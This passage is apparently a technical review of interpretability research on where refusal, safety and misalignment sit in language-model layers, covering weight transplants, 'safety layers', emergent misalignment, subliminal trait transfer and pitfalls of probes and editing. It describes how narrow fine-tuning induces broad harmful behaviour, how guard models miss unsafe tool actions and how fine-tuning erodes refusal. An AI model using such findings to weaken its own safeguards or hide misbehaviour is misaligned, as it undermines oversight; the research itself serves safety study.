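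Post-training made the directions more consistent across layers. In the base Llama-3.1-8B, the directions pointed the wrong way in 33 percent of layers, meaning that posts about a moral concern scored lower than posts about social conventions. After post-training, they did so in only 4 percent. However, a questionnaire measures only a model's answers about morality. A model steered towards "care" might rate compassion as more important and still treat a user carelessly, so the effect of steering on conduct needs a separate test.

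Models can also represent a safety-relevant distinction and fail to use it. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) studied guard models, which label the behaviour of other AI systems as safe or unsafe. They used pairs of records of an AI system calling a software tool. The records in each pair differed only in the tool's description, which made the same final action unsafe in one of them. Three guard models did no better than chance at giving the unsafe record the higher risk score.

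Yet a direction inside the same models ranked up to 94 percent of the pairs correctly. Its accuracy was highest in intermediate layers and fell towards the last layer, from which the guard produces its label. As a control, the researchers made the same change to the description of a tool that the system never called. The direction then did little better than chance, so it was responding to the change's effect on the action rather than to the edit alone.

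The guards' scores distinguished openly harmful content from harmless content, so their problem wasn't a general failure to use what they represent. The directions for the two kinds of risk were nearly at right angles, and each ranked pairs of its own kind more accurately than pairs of the other kind. A direction that tracks harmful words may therefore reveal little about whether a model recognises a harmful action.

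## Which layers does safety training change?

Persona directions describe a model's activations rather than the weights that produce its behaviour. Ordinary post-training adjusts weights in every layer, so the more useful question is which adjustments change the model's behaviour. Researchers can test this by transplanting weights between models.

### Transplanting refusal

Zong and colleagues transplanted weights between a safety-trained model and its counterpart without that training, in two pairs of models. The Qwen pair (RealSafe-R1-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B) has 28 layers, and the Llama pair (saferlhf_ultra_sft and Llama-3.1-8B) has 32. From each of three benchmarks, they took 30 harmful requests that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered.

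The table gives the number of these requests that each hybrid refused on TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench, in that order.

| Copied weights | Qwen pair | Llama pair |
|---|---|---|
| All MLPs | 19, 17, 27 | 21, 4, 17 |
| All attention | 5, 2, 10 | 5, 0, 0 |
| First half of the layers | 8, 11, 10 | 18, 2, 10 |
| Second half of the layers | 9, 11, 18 | 0, 2, 0 |
| First five layers | 1, 3, 2 | 1, 0, 0 |
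| Five middle layers | 8, 2, 11 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Last five layers | 4, 2, 7 | 0, 0, 0 |
| MLPs of layers 8 to 11 | 7, 3, 10 | 2, 0, 1 |

Copying MLP weights restored far more refusals than copying attention weights did. In a larger test on the Qwen pair with 100 harmful requests, the MLPs restored 61 refusals and attention restored 8. Size may explain part of the difference, because MLPs contain several times as many weights as attention in these models, so copying them transfers more of what training changed.

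Copying the MLPs also transferred mistaken refusals. Zong and colleagues collected 100 harmless requests that the safety-trained Qwen model refused. The hybrid with all the MLPs copied refused 33 of them, while the hybrid with copied attention weights refused only 2.

The depth of the layers that restored the most refusals differed between the two pairs. In the Llama pair, the first half of the layers restored 18 refusals on one benchmark and 10 on another, while the second half restored none on either. In the Qwen pair, the second half restored at least as many refusals as the first on every benchmark, and in the larger test it restored 44 compared with 24. Five whole layers from the middle restored no refusals in the Llama pair. In the larger Qwen test, the middle five restored 8 of 100 refusals, the same number as the first five or the last five.

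The Llama pair may also differ in more than safety training. The safety-trained model comes from the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B, while the counterpart's name suggests the plain base model. If so, the copied weights also reflect general training as an assistant, and a hybrid might need much of that before it can refuse anything recognisably.

### The block at layers 8 to 11

The evidence for "mid-network" weights comes from a finer search, in which Zong and colleagues divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers. Starting from the counterpart without safety training, they added whichever block restored the most refusals, then repeated this with the remaining blocks. In all six searches, one for each pair and benchmark, the block at layers 8 to 11 was chosen first. That block lies roughly a third of the way up the stack in both pairs, so the result can't show whether layer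 number or relative depth matters.

The block came first in all six comparisons, but the margins were small. In the Llama pair, it restored 2, 0 and 1 refusals. On SGXSTest, it tied with other blocks in both pairs, and came first only because the researchers broke ties by counting other safe answers. In the larger Qwen test, it restored 13 of 100 refusals, and the next best block, at layers 20 to 23, restored 11. The models' output is partly random, so a model might answer a request once and refuse it the next time, and differences of one or two refusals could easily be chance.

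The blocks also depend heavily on one another. In the Llama pair, copying the eight blocks one at a time restored a total of 3 refusals on TwinPrompt, while copying them all together restored 21. Most of the refusals must therefore depend on combinations of blocks, as in the four-layer toy network when the older version lacked both of the layers it needed. In the Qwen pair on AdvBench, by contrast, the single blocks restored a total of 47 refusals on only 30 requests, so more than one block must have been able to restore the same refusal on its own.

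Adding safety-trained blocks sometimes reduced refusals. On TwinPrompt, the Qwen hybrid refused 24 requests with six blocks and 19 with all seven. Adding a layer within the block at layers 8 to 11 could also reduce refusals. On SGXSTest, layer 8 alone restored 5 refusals, but layers 8 and 10 together restored none. A layer's effect depends so much on which other safety-trained layers are included that no single number can express how much of the refusal behaviour it stores.

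Zong and colleagues don't say which five middle layers they used, but if they centred them on the midpoint, all five would lie above the block at layers 8 to 11. The weights the researchers single out would then be in the lower-middle part of the stack, and the poor result for the "middle" layers would not contradict the result for the block.

### Contiguous "safety layers"

An earlier paper, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), reported that a small set of contiguous layers in the middle of a model is crucial for distinguishing harmful requests from normal ones.

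They began by comparing activations at the last token of each request. Let $h_\ell(q)$ be the vector for request $q$ at layer $\ell$, with $u$ and $u'$ as two harmless requests and $m$ as a harmful one. The gap between the two kinds of request is

$$g_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[\angle(h_\ell(u), h_\ell(m))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\angle(h_\ell(u), h_\ell(u'))\big],$$

where $\angle$ is the angle between two vectors. The gap was close to zero in the first few layers, widened quickly in the middle and then levelled off. The layers where it widened gave a first estimate of the safety layers.

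To find the exact borders, the researchers multiplied all the weights in a candidate range of layers by a constant and counted how often the model refused harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process?" They reasoned that amplifying safety-related layers makes a model overcautious, while including an unrelated layer weakens the effect. They extended the range one layer at a time and put the upper border where refusals peaked.

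Seminar slides on the paper by Baek list the resulting ranges:

| Model | Safety layers | Approximate relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 of 32 | 19–38% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 6–14 of 32 | 19–44% |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 of 32 | 34–47% |
| Gemma 2B | 6–11 of 18 | 33–61% |

The block at layers 8 to 11 falls within the range for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which looks like support from an independent method. However, in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated both parts of the procedure on the same four models and replicated the results of only one part.

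Li and colleagues easily reproduced the gap in the activations, which appeared at nearly the same depths with the original harmful requests and with nine new sets. They could not reproduce the exact borders. The original code for detecting refusals was unavailable, so they used GPT-4 as a judge, after checking that it agreed closely with a human. For Llama 2, they couldn't match the original number of refusals even before changing any weights. The upper border also depended on which harmless questions they used. For Llama 3, refusals peaked when the range ended at layer 13, 16 or 28, and for Llama 2 there were peaks at 16, 20, 24 and 29.

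The finding that held up is about what researchers can read from the activations, while the one that failed was about the weights. A widening gap still shows roughly the layer at which the two kinds of request start to look different at the last token, though attention may have moved the distinction there from earlier tokens.

According to the slides, safety training produced the gap, which didn't appear in the same way in the base models. This and Weng and colleagues' finding that probes could already detect harmfulness in base models can both be true, because a probe can find a distinction along one direction even when the overall angle between the vectors hardly changes.

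Other signals are most readable in much later layers. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) used sparse autoencoders on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, in eight languages, to find features that predict whether a model's own response will be harmful. These features carried almost no information in the early layers. They were most informative in the last third of the layers, in every language for Qwen and Gemma and in most languages for Llama. The later peak makes sense because predicting a response is different from recognising a harmful request. It also shows why the layer where a signal is most readable is a poor guide to which weights safety training changed.

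### Do different datasets lead to the same weights?

If safety had a fixed place in the weights, researchers should find roughly the same place whichever harmful requests they use. Li and colleagues tested this for three more methods that select parts smaller than a layer. The first scores individual weights with one of two formulas, SNIP or Wanda. The second, SafeNeuron, selects neurons, which here means rows or columns of a weight matrix. The third, NLSR, selects weights in a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that researchers train while keeping the original ones fixed.

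For each method and model, Li and colleagues identified a "safety region" ten times, with ten different datasets. They measured agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the number of weights or neurons in all the regions divided by the number in at least one:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_{10}|}{|S_1 \cup S_2 \cup \dots \cup S_{10}|}.$$

Suppose one dataset picks out weights 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another picks out 3, 4, 5 and 6. They share two of six weights, so the IoU is 0.33. Suppose weight 3 is also important for ordinary harmless requests. Removing it from both regions leaves one shared weight out of five, and the IoU drops to 0.20. Li and colleagues used a dataset of ordinary requests to remove the weights involved in general ability in this way and see how much the regions still overlapped.

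| Method | What it selects | IoU | IoU without general-ability weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Adapter weights | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The ranges cover different models and, for SNIP and Wanda, different cut-offs for how many weights to select. Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't reliably find a stable safety region. The drop in the last column suggests that much of the overlap between the regions was needed for understanding requests in general.

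But an IoU across ten sets is a very strict measure. If ten regions of 100 weights each have 80 weights in common, and the other 20 in each region are unique to it, the union has 80 + 200 = 280 weights and the IoU is only 0.29, although any two regions share 80 percent of their weights. Ten random selections of 1 percent of a model's weights would have an IoU of practically zero. Most of these methods therefore find some of the same weights each time, even if the exact region varies.

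Nine of the ten datasets came from one source. For SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding the last of these nine lowered the overlap without general-ability neurons by 3.3 percent, while adding the dataset from another source last lowered it by 23.7 percent. Adding harmful requests from a new source may therefore change the region more than adding another dataset from the same source.

However, these results provide little evidence about how layers differ. SNIP, Wanda and NLSR select a fixed share of the weights in every matrix they examine, so they will always find "safety weights" in every layer. Even if the regions they find are stable, that doesn't show that any layer matters more than another.

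*Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao et al., 2025), which introduced SafeNeuron, found safety neurons mainly in attention and described the first several layers as managing safety together. Zong and colleagues located safety mainly outside attention and in somewhat later layers. But the two methods measure different things. SafeNeuron identifies neurons that a model needs when it processes harmful requests, and a base model may already have many of those. A transplant identifies only weights that differ between the two models. An early attention head that detects threats could therefore be essential for refusal even if safety training never changed it.

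Developers want to locate the right region so they can freeze it, keeping its weights fixed while they train the model for a new purpose. Results on freezing are also mixed. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* reports that freezing the layers it identified largely preserved safety, and Zhao et al. reported a similar benefit for the neurons they identified. According to Li and colleagues, the researchers who applied SNIP and Wanda to safety found that freezing the regions they identified did not prevent fine-tuning from weakening safety.

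### Narrow training that causes broad misbehaviour

Further training can also make a model less safe in unexpected ways. In emergent misalignment, a model trained to do one narrow harmful thing, such as write insecure code or give harmful medical advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers have looked for the components responsible by comparing the model before and after this training.

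Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of the 36-layer model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. For each copy, they extracted a misalignment direction, much as others extract persona directions. They then inserted the output of one attention head at a time from the misaligned copy into the original model, and measured how far it moved the residual stream at layer 23 along this direction.

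Three heads were among the top five in all three copies. One is in layer 18 and two are in layer 21 (counting from 0), which are 53 and 61 percent of the way through the model. The researchers then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the original model while the copy wrote its answers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers, unchanged | Top five heads replaced | Random heads from the same layers replaced |
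|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, but the comparison with random heads from the same layers is fairly convincing evidence that these particular heads matter. The test doesn't show that training stored the misbehaviour in them, because their outputs may have changed only in response to different input from lower layers. Copying only these heads' weights into the original model would test whether the heads themselves had learned the behaviour.

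Haseeb and Tahir's search could only find heads below layer 23, because they excluded higher heads, which can't affect the residual stream at that layer. They chose layer 23 because the original and misaligned models differed clearly there, but they warn that this difference doesn't show where the misalignment first arises.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to prevent the misbehaviour at a similar relative depth. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features after the 20th of the 32 layers in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that could both cause and reduce misalignment. During training on bad advice, they added a penalty whenever one of these features became more active than in the original model:

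$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_k \max\big(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{original}}\big)^2.$$

Here $z_k$ is the activation of feature $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A mirrored term covers features that become less active as a model becomes misaligned. The method reduced broad misbehaviour by up to 95 percent, while the model still learned most of the narrow task.

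With much longer training, however, the misbehaviour came back. Ustaomeroglu and Qu patched activations to find how the model now produced it, and patching earlier layers reduced it more than patching layer 20 or later ones. Blocking the behaviour at layer 20 therefore worked under ordinary training, but longer training could produce it in another way.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

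In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait. For example, researchers train a "teacher" model to prefer owls and have it write lists of numbers. A "student" that starts from the same original model and trains on these numbers may also come to prefer owls. A 2025 study reported that early layers were critical for this transfer.

That may not hold for all models. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) studied models that process both images and text. Teacher models that preferred a certain animal or facial feature counted shapes in unrelated pictures and then wrote numbers. Students trained on these numbers chose the teacher's favourite animal up to about 10 percentage points more often than control students. But training only the first language layer did not reproduce the transfer, although it had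 in earlier work on language-only models.

Their explanation of subliminal learning suggests why the important layers could vary. Let $\Delta$ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its preference, and $\delta$ the change that the numbers cause in the student. The squared distance between the student's weights and the teacher's then changes by

$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2 - 2\,\delta\cdot\Delta.$$

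If $\delta\cdot\Delta$ is positive, a small enough step brings the student closer to the teacher, even though the training data never mentions the preference. This product is a sum over layers,

$$\delta\cdot\Delta = \sum_\ell \delta_\ell\cdot\Delta_\ell,$$

so a layer contributes only if the teacher and the student both changed it, and in similar directions. Early layers would be critical if most of the agreement happened to be there, but nothing in the equation requires that.

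*Subliminal Steering* (2026) supports the idea that the location of a transferred trait depends on the teacher rather than being fixed at one layer. Instead of training the teacher to have a preference, the researchers added a steering vector to a range of its layers while it generated the student's training data. They then measured how the student's activations had shifted relative to the original model. The shift matched the steering vector best at about the layers where they had steered the teacher, and when they steered higher layers, the best match moved up too. This held in four models. Because the researchers measured activations, the result doesn't establish which of the student's weights changed.

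### Adapters and full training

Many of these experiments trained LoRA adapters rather than all of a model's weights. For a weight matrix $W$, an adapter learns two narrow matrices $B$ and $A$ and uses

$$W' = W + s\,BA,$$

where $s$ is a fixed scale. The rank, which is the number of columns in $B$, limits how complicated the change can be. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an adapter of rank 1 has 8,192 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the original.

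Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, produced emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with just one rank-1 adapter. Because they chose where to put the adapter, the result shows that a change there is sufficient to cause misalignment, but not that ordinary training would put the behaviour in the same place. They also found that a sudden turn in the adapter's direction, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, did not consistently accompany changes in behaviour.

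Training all the weights may not produce a behaviour that training a low-rank adapter does. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), training a rank-32 LoRA adapter on insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B broadly misaligned, but full training on the same data did not. The adapter moved the model's activations towards a misalignment direction, while full training moved them away from it. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Feng, Springer and colleagues found that subliminal learning was typically absent under full training but could be strong with low-rank adapters. They suggest that restricting training favours simple changes, which may carry over more easily to unrelated situations.

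Haseeb and Tahir used LoRA, as did Ustaomeroglu and Qu, so the depths they report may not apply to models whose developers trained every weight. To check this, researchers would need a case in which both kinds of training produce the same misbehaviour. They could then transplant the changed weights block by block, as Zong and colleagues did for refusal.

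## When is evidence of location misleading?

The layers that researchers link to a behaviour can depend on how they search for it. For instance, the safety regions that Li and colleagues found changed with the set of harmful requests used to find them. Experiments on factual knowledge show how serious such problems can be, because a fact usually has one correct answer and researchers can easily check whether changing a layer changes the model's answer.

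### Editing a layer where the fact isn't stored

In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching for finding where a model recalls a fact. A researcher runs the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of", then adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" so that the model loses the answer. Restoring the original activations at a layer $\ell$ may bring the answer back. With $p$ as the probability of "Seattle", the tracing effect is

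$$T_\ell = \frac{p_{\text{restored at } \ell} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}.$$

In one run, the noise lowered this probability from 0.923 to 0.001, so a restoration that raised it to 0.46 would have an effect of about 0.5.

On average, MLPs in the early-to-middle layers had the largest effects. Meng and colleagues therefore designed ROME, an editing method that rewrites the weights of one MLP in this range. By default, ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J's 28 layers.

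Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing identifies the right layer to edit. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used ROME to replace each one with a falsehood at nine different layers. Tracing placed many of the facts outside the usual editing range, for example at layers 16 to 20. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, edits at layer 6 should have worked best for the facts that tracing placed there. But the correlation between tracing results and editing success at layer 6 was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 percent.

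These percentages partly reflect how well ROME works. It achieved more than 96 percent of the largest possible change at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

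Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, an edit to one layer can change a behavior that the layer did not produce. In the four-layer toy network, layer 4 adds nothing, but an editor could give it weights that subtract 1 from the second slot, and the model would stop refusing.

An example in *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that real edits can also override a fact without changing how the model originally recalled it. The researchers edited the 48-layer GPT2-XL to give Germany as Elon Musk's birthplace. Before the edit, "South" (for South Africa) became the logit lens's top prediction only at layer 42. After an edit at layer 17, "Germany" was the top prediction from layer 24. Editing layer 7, the layer that tracing identified, had a similar result.

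Tracing sometimes predicts which layers are best to edit. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. They edited facts in every window of four neighbouring layers and compared the success rates with the tracing effects. The rank correlation was 0.98 in the model LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in later layers even though the tracing effect had declined. Poor tracing doesn't explain the low correlation, because two other ways of locating the facts agreed closely with tracing in both models.

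The 0.98 is consistent with the result for GPT-J, because Park and Jo compared averages over many facts, while Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. Tracing can help identify which layers are good to edit in general and still be no help in choosing where to edit a particular fact.

The best layers to edit also varied between related models. Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5, but its best window was layers 4 to 7, compared with 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5. Park and Jo found these windows by testing every position on a separate set of 500 facts, after default settings had failed to transfer reliably. Such a sweep finds the best layers to edit, which may not be the layers that store the facts.

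### Random locations can work just as well

A sweep over layers may still favour the expected location if the edits are better there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found this problem in a well-known experiment on truthfulness. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of misconceptions. Probes identified the 16 heads that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a steering vector to these heads made answers more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

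This is weaker evidence than it looks that truthfulness is located in the 16 heads, because the steering vectors came from the same activations as the probes. A head whose activations barely distinguish true answers from false ones will get a noisy steering vector, so steering may fail there even if the head could strongly influence the answers.

Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible intervention at each location. They trained a rank-1 adapter to make true answers more likely than false ones, but allowed it to write only through the chosen heads. Using the 16 probe-selected heads worked about as well as training an adapter for all the heads, but using 16 random heads often worked equally well.

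They then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these each matched the full adapter on its own, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. Since several heads were each sufficient, success at one of them can't show that truthfulness is located there.

The other 19 heads did less well, so location still made some difference. The probe-selected heads also had a slight advantage when the model chose between fixed answers instead of writing its own. The study covers only one model and one behaviour, but one counterexample is enough to show that a successful edit doesn't establish where a behaviour is located. A fair test would check whether the best edit at the proposed site clearly outperforms the best edits trained at many random sites.

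Experiments that compare how well personas can be steered at different layers may have the same bias. Most of them compute each layer's steering vector as a difference of average activations, so the layer that appears best may be the one where this method produces the cleanest vector.

### Different phrasings, different layers

If a fact had a fixed location, tracing should find it in the same layer however the prompt is worded. Benz and colleagues tried several phrasings in GPT2-XL.

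| Prompt | Answer | Layer with the strongest trace | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | Paris | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | Paris | 12 of 48 | 25% |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | Paris | 20 of 48 | 42% |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | Seattle | 18 of 48 | 38% |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | Seattle | 14 of 48 | 29% |

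These are a few examples from a demonstration of a software tool, not a systematic sample. The prompts aren't perfect paraphrases, because "the most iconic structure in" could just as well continue with "France". Benz and colleagues also note that the results tended to fall in a similar region. The results are therefore consistent with a claim about the lower-middle part of the stack, but not with one about a particular layer.

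Tracing is also less precise than it seems when its result is reported as a single layer. Restoring one MLP usually has little effect, so researchers restore several neighbouring ones together. Hase and colleagues used windows of five layers, and Park and Jo used windows of ten, almost a third of a 32-layer model.

Researchers can make such a result more reliable by tracing many phrasings of each fact, reporting how much the layer varies, and checking whether a layer chosen on some phrasings also works on the rest. Zhang and colleagues used a similar safeguard when they trained probes for rules like ABBA on one set of words and tested them on another.

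### Readable early, used late

Probes and interventions can point to different depths even when both work as intended. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examines whether a model picks up how expert its conversation partner is, using research-planning dialogues between characters at four levels of expertise, all played by language models. Probe accuracy for the partner's expertise was highest in the early layers and fell to near chance before the model's midpoint.

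In one study, patching in the difference between levels of expertise at the layer where probes worked best barely changed the model's state in a chosen late layer. When the same change was made past the midpoint, it carried through almost completely, and its effect was more than ten times as large. A developer who relied on the probe would therefore intervene at a depth where it made almost no difference. The study covers only one model and artificial dialogues, and it measured the model's internal state rather than the wording of its replies.

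*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the expertise of a model's audience could be read almost perfectly from the model's activations, but steering along the corresponding direction had no effect on behaviour. Later layers may never use this information, or they may use it in a form that a single direction doesn't capture.

Probes also can't locate a capability when they are equally accurate at every layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a probe that was 100 percent accurate at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images. Interventions had their main effect at layer 5. A probe restricted to one direction was informative from layer 0 to layer 15 but still didn't single out layer 5.

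Researchers can guard against misleading probe results by intervening at every layer where a probe succeeds and comparing the effect with that of random directions of the same size. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) reports a layer-by-layer sweep of this kind in Llama models. Swapping activations between two similar prompts changed the answer up to a certain depth, but largely not beyond it. The paper interprets this depth as the point where the model stops reading the instruction and starts carrying it out. But the sweep may only show where the information moved to token positions whose activations the researchers didn't swap, so they need to vary the positions as well as the layers.

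### When other parts compensate

Deleting a component can also mislead, because the rest of the model may make up for the loss. For each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured how much the layer's output directly raised the score of the predicted word, and how much the score fell when they replaced that output with one from another prompt. In most layers, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. It would be expected to be at least as large, since the replacement also deprives later layers of their normal input. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than before.

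*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help the model choose "Mary" over "John", but removing all three changes the correct name's 2.57-logit lead by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing the three heads together with these eight does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

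To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measured how much more important each head became after they removed the three main heads. This measure ranked a known backup above another head 94 percent of the time. When they instead removed control sets of three heads, matched for depth and damage, the figure fell to 40 percent, below the 50 percent expected by chance. The backups therefore compensate specifically for the loss of the three main heads.

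Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation of compensation. They argue that the compensating parts don't switch on after the damage, but were already opposing the removed part and now have less to oppose. To test this, they varied a signal gradually instead of deleting it. With $\lambda = 1$ as the normal signal, 0 as no signal and −1 as the opposite signal, they found that the contribution of a later component $r$ roughly follows a straight line:

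$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a counterweight. Suppose a head normally adds 2 to the score of the right answer, and a counterweight has $\text{own}_r = 0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -0.8$.

| What is removed | Head adds | Counterweight adds | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | −0.3 | 1.7 | – |
| The head | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
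| The counterweight | 2 | 0 | 2 | −0.3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 |

Removing the head causes a loss of only 1.2, although it had been adding 2, so the model seems to repair itself. Removing both parts causes a loss of 1.7, about 1.9 times the sum of the separate losses (0.9). Joint damage that exceeds the sum, as in GPT-2 small, therefore doesn't show that a dormant backup took over. Partial interventions can distinguish the two explanations, because a counterweight responds in proportion to the lost signal, while a backup would stay inactive until the loss reached some threshold.

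Ahmad and colleagues tested this on true-or-false questions in four models. Of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the response at intermediate strengths fairly well. In GPT-2 small, on the same kind of Mary-and-John sentence, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. In the four larger models, the researchers had selected components that wrote words related to truth or falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for other components.

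The amount of compensation can also depend on a model's size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of sentence to compare six Pythia models. They removed enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to take away 0.5 logits of direct support. In the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network more than made up for the loss, and the right name's lead rose by about 0.05 logits. In the largest, with 12 billion, the lead fell by about 0.38 logits.

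Much of the difference came from heads that normally lower the score of the name the model is about to choose. They subtracted about 1.1 logits in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so when the retrieved signal weakened, their subtraction could shrink much more in the smallest model, offsetting more of the loss. In an ablation study, the retrieval heads would therefore seem almost irrelevant in the small model and important in the large one, even if the ablation removed the same amount of direct support from both. This is a reason to interpret layer deletions in small models cautiously, although the finding concerns particular heads on one task. It also adds to the evidence from Garcia's swap and replacement tests that how dispensable a part seems depends on the intervention.

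### Structure in untrained networks

Some methods find apparently meaningful structure even in untrained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the features scored about as well as those from trained models on two common measures: how accurately they reconstruct the activations and how well automatically written explanations describe them.

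Probes can also be misleading. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, reports that probes on the residual stream reached 94 percent accuracy in a trained model and 84 percent in a randomly initialised one. An untrained network still gives each token its own embedding, which the residual stream carries to later layers, so a probe can solve many tasks by recognising individual words.

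Autoencoders for the trained model did significantly better on most of the benchmark's tests that use labelled data, so training does make a difference. But most of the 94 percent can't count as evidence of what the model learned. Researchers making a claim about depth should plot the same curve for an untrained copy of the model. If both curves peak in the middle, the peak may come from the architecture and the input text. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues made this kind of comparison for synergistic heads in Pythia-1B.

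### Choosing the layer beforehand

Many studies examine only one layer, often a middle one, as Lu and colleagues did for roles and Moskvoretskii and colleagues did for persona directions during pretraining. This is reasonable when the aim is to compare roles or stages of training. But readers can easily mistake the result for evidence that personas are located in the middle layers, when the researchers may never have tested whether layer 5 or layer 30 would work as well. Lu and colleagues did, however, check the Assistant Axis at every layer.

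Testing every layer solves this problem but creates another if researchers then report the best result from the same data. Suppose a probe is truly 80 percent accurate at each of 32 layers, and the researcher tests it on 100 texts. The typical error of each measurement is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04.$$

If the errors were independent across layers, the best of the 32 results would average about 88 percent, and the researcher would appear to have found a special layer when the difference was due to chance. Errors at neighbouring layers are usually similar, so chance inflates the best result by less than this. The researcher can remove the inflation by choosing the layer on one set of texts and measuring its accuracy on another.

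### The controls together

The table lists the main controls, along with the results that would weaken a claim about location.

| Evidence | Control | Result that would weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A successful edit or steering vector | The best available intervention at every layer and at random sites | Many other sites work equally well |
| A trace or patch on one prompt | Many phrasings, with some held out | The layer moves with the wording |
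| An accurate probe | Interventions at the same layers, and the same probe on an untrained copy | Changing the information has no effect, or the untrained copy scores almost as well |
| A harmless deletion, taken to show that a part isn't involved | Partial interventions, and removal of several parts together | The part turns out to matter when others can't compensate |
| A result at one chosen layer | All layers, with the choice made on separate data | Other layers do as well, or the advantage disappears on new data |
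| An explanation of why the location varies | Predictions written down before testing new models | The predictions fail |

In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) applied several of these controls to a small failure of AI agents. A user asks an agent to send the draft addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft the user means, even though only one is addressed to Sam. The researchers looked for the layer where the model decides between asking and acting. They needed models that sometimes asked and sometimes acted, and only five of the thirteen model families they considered did both.

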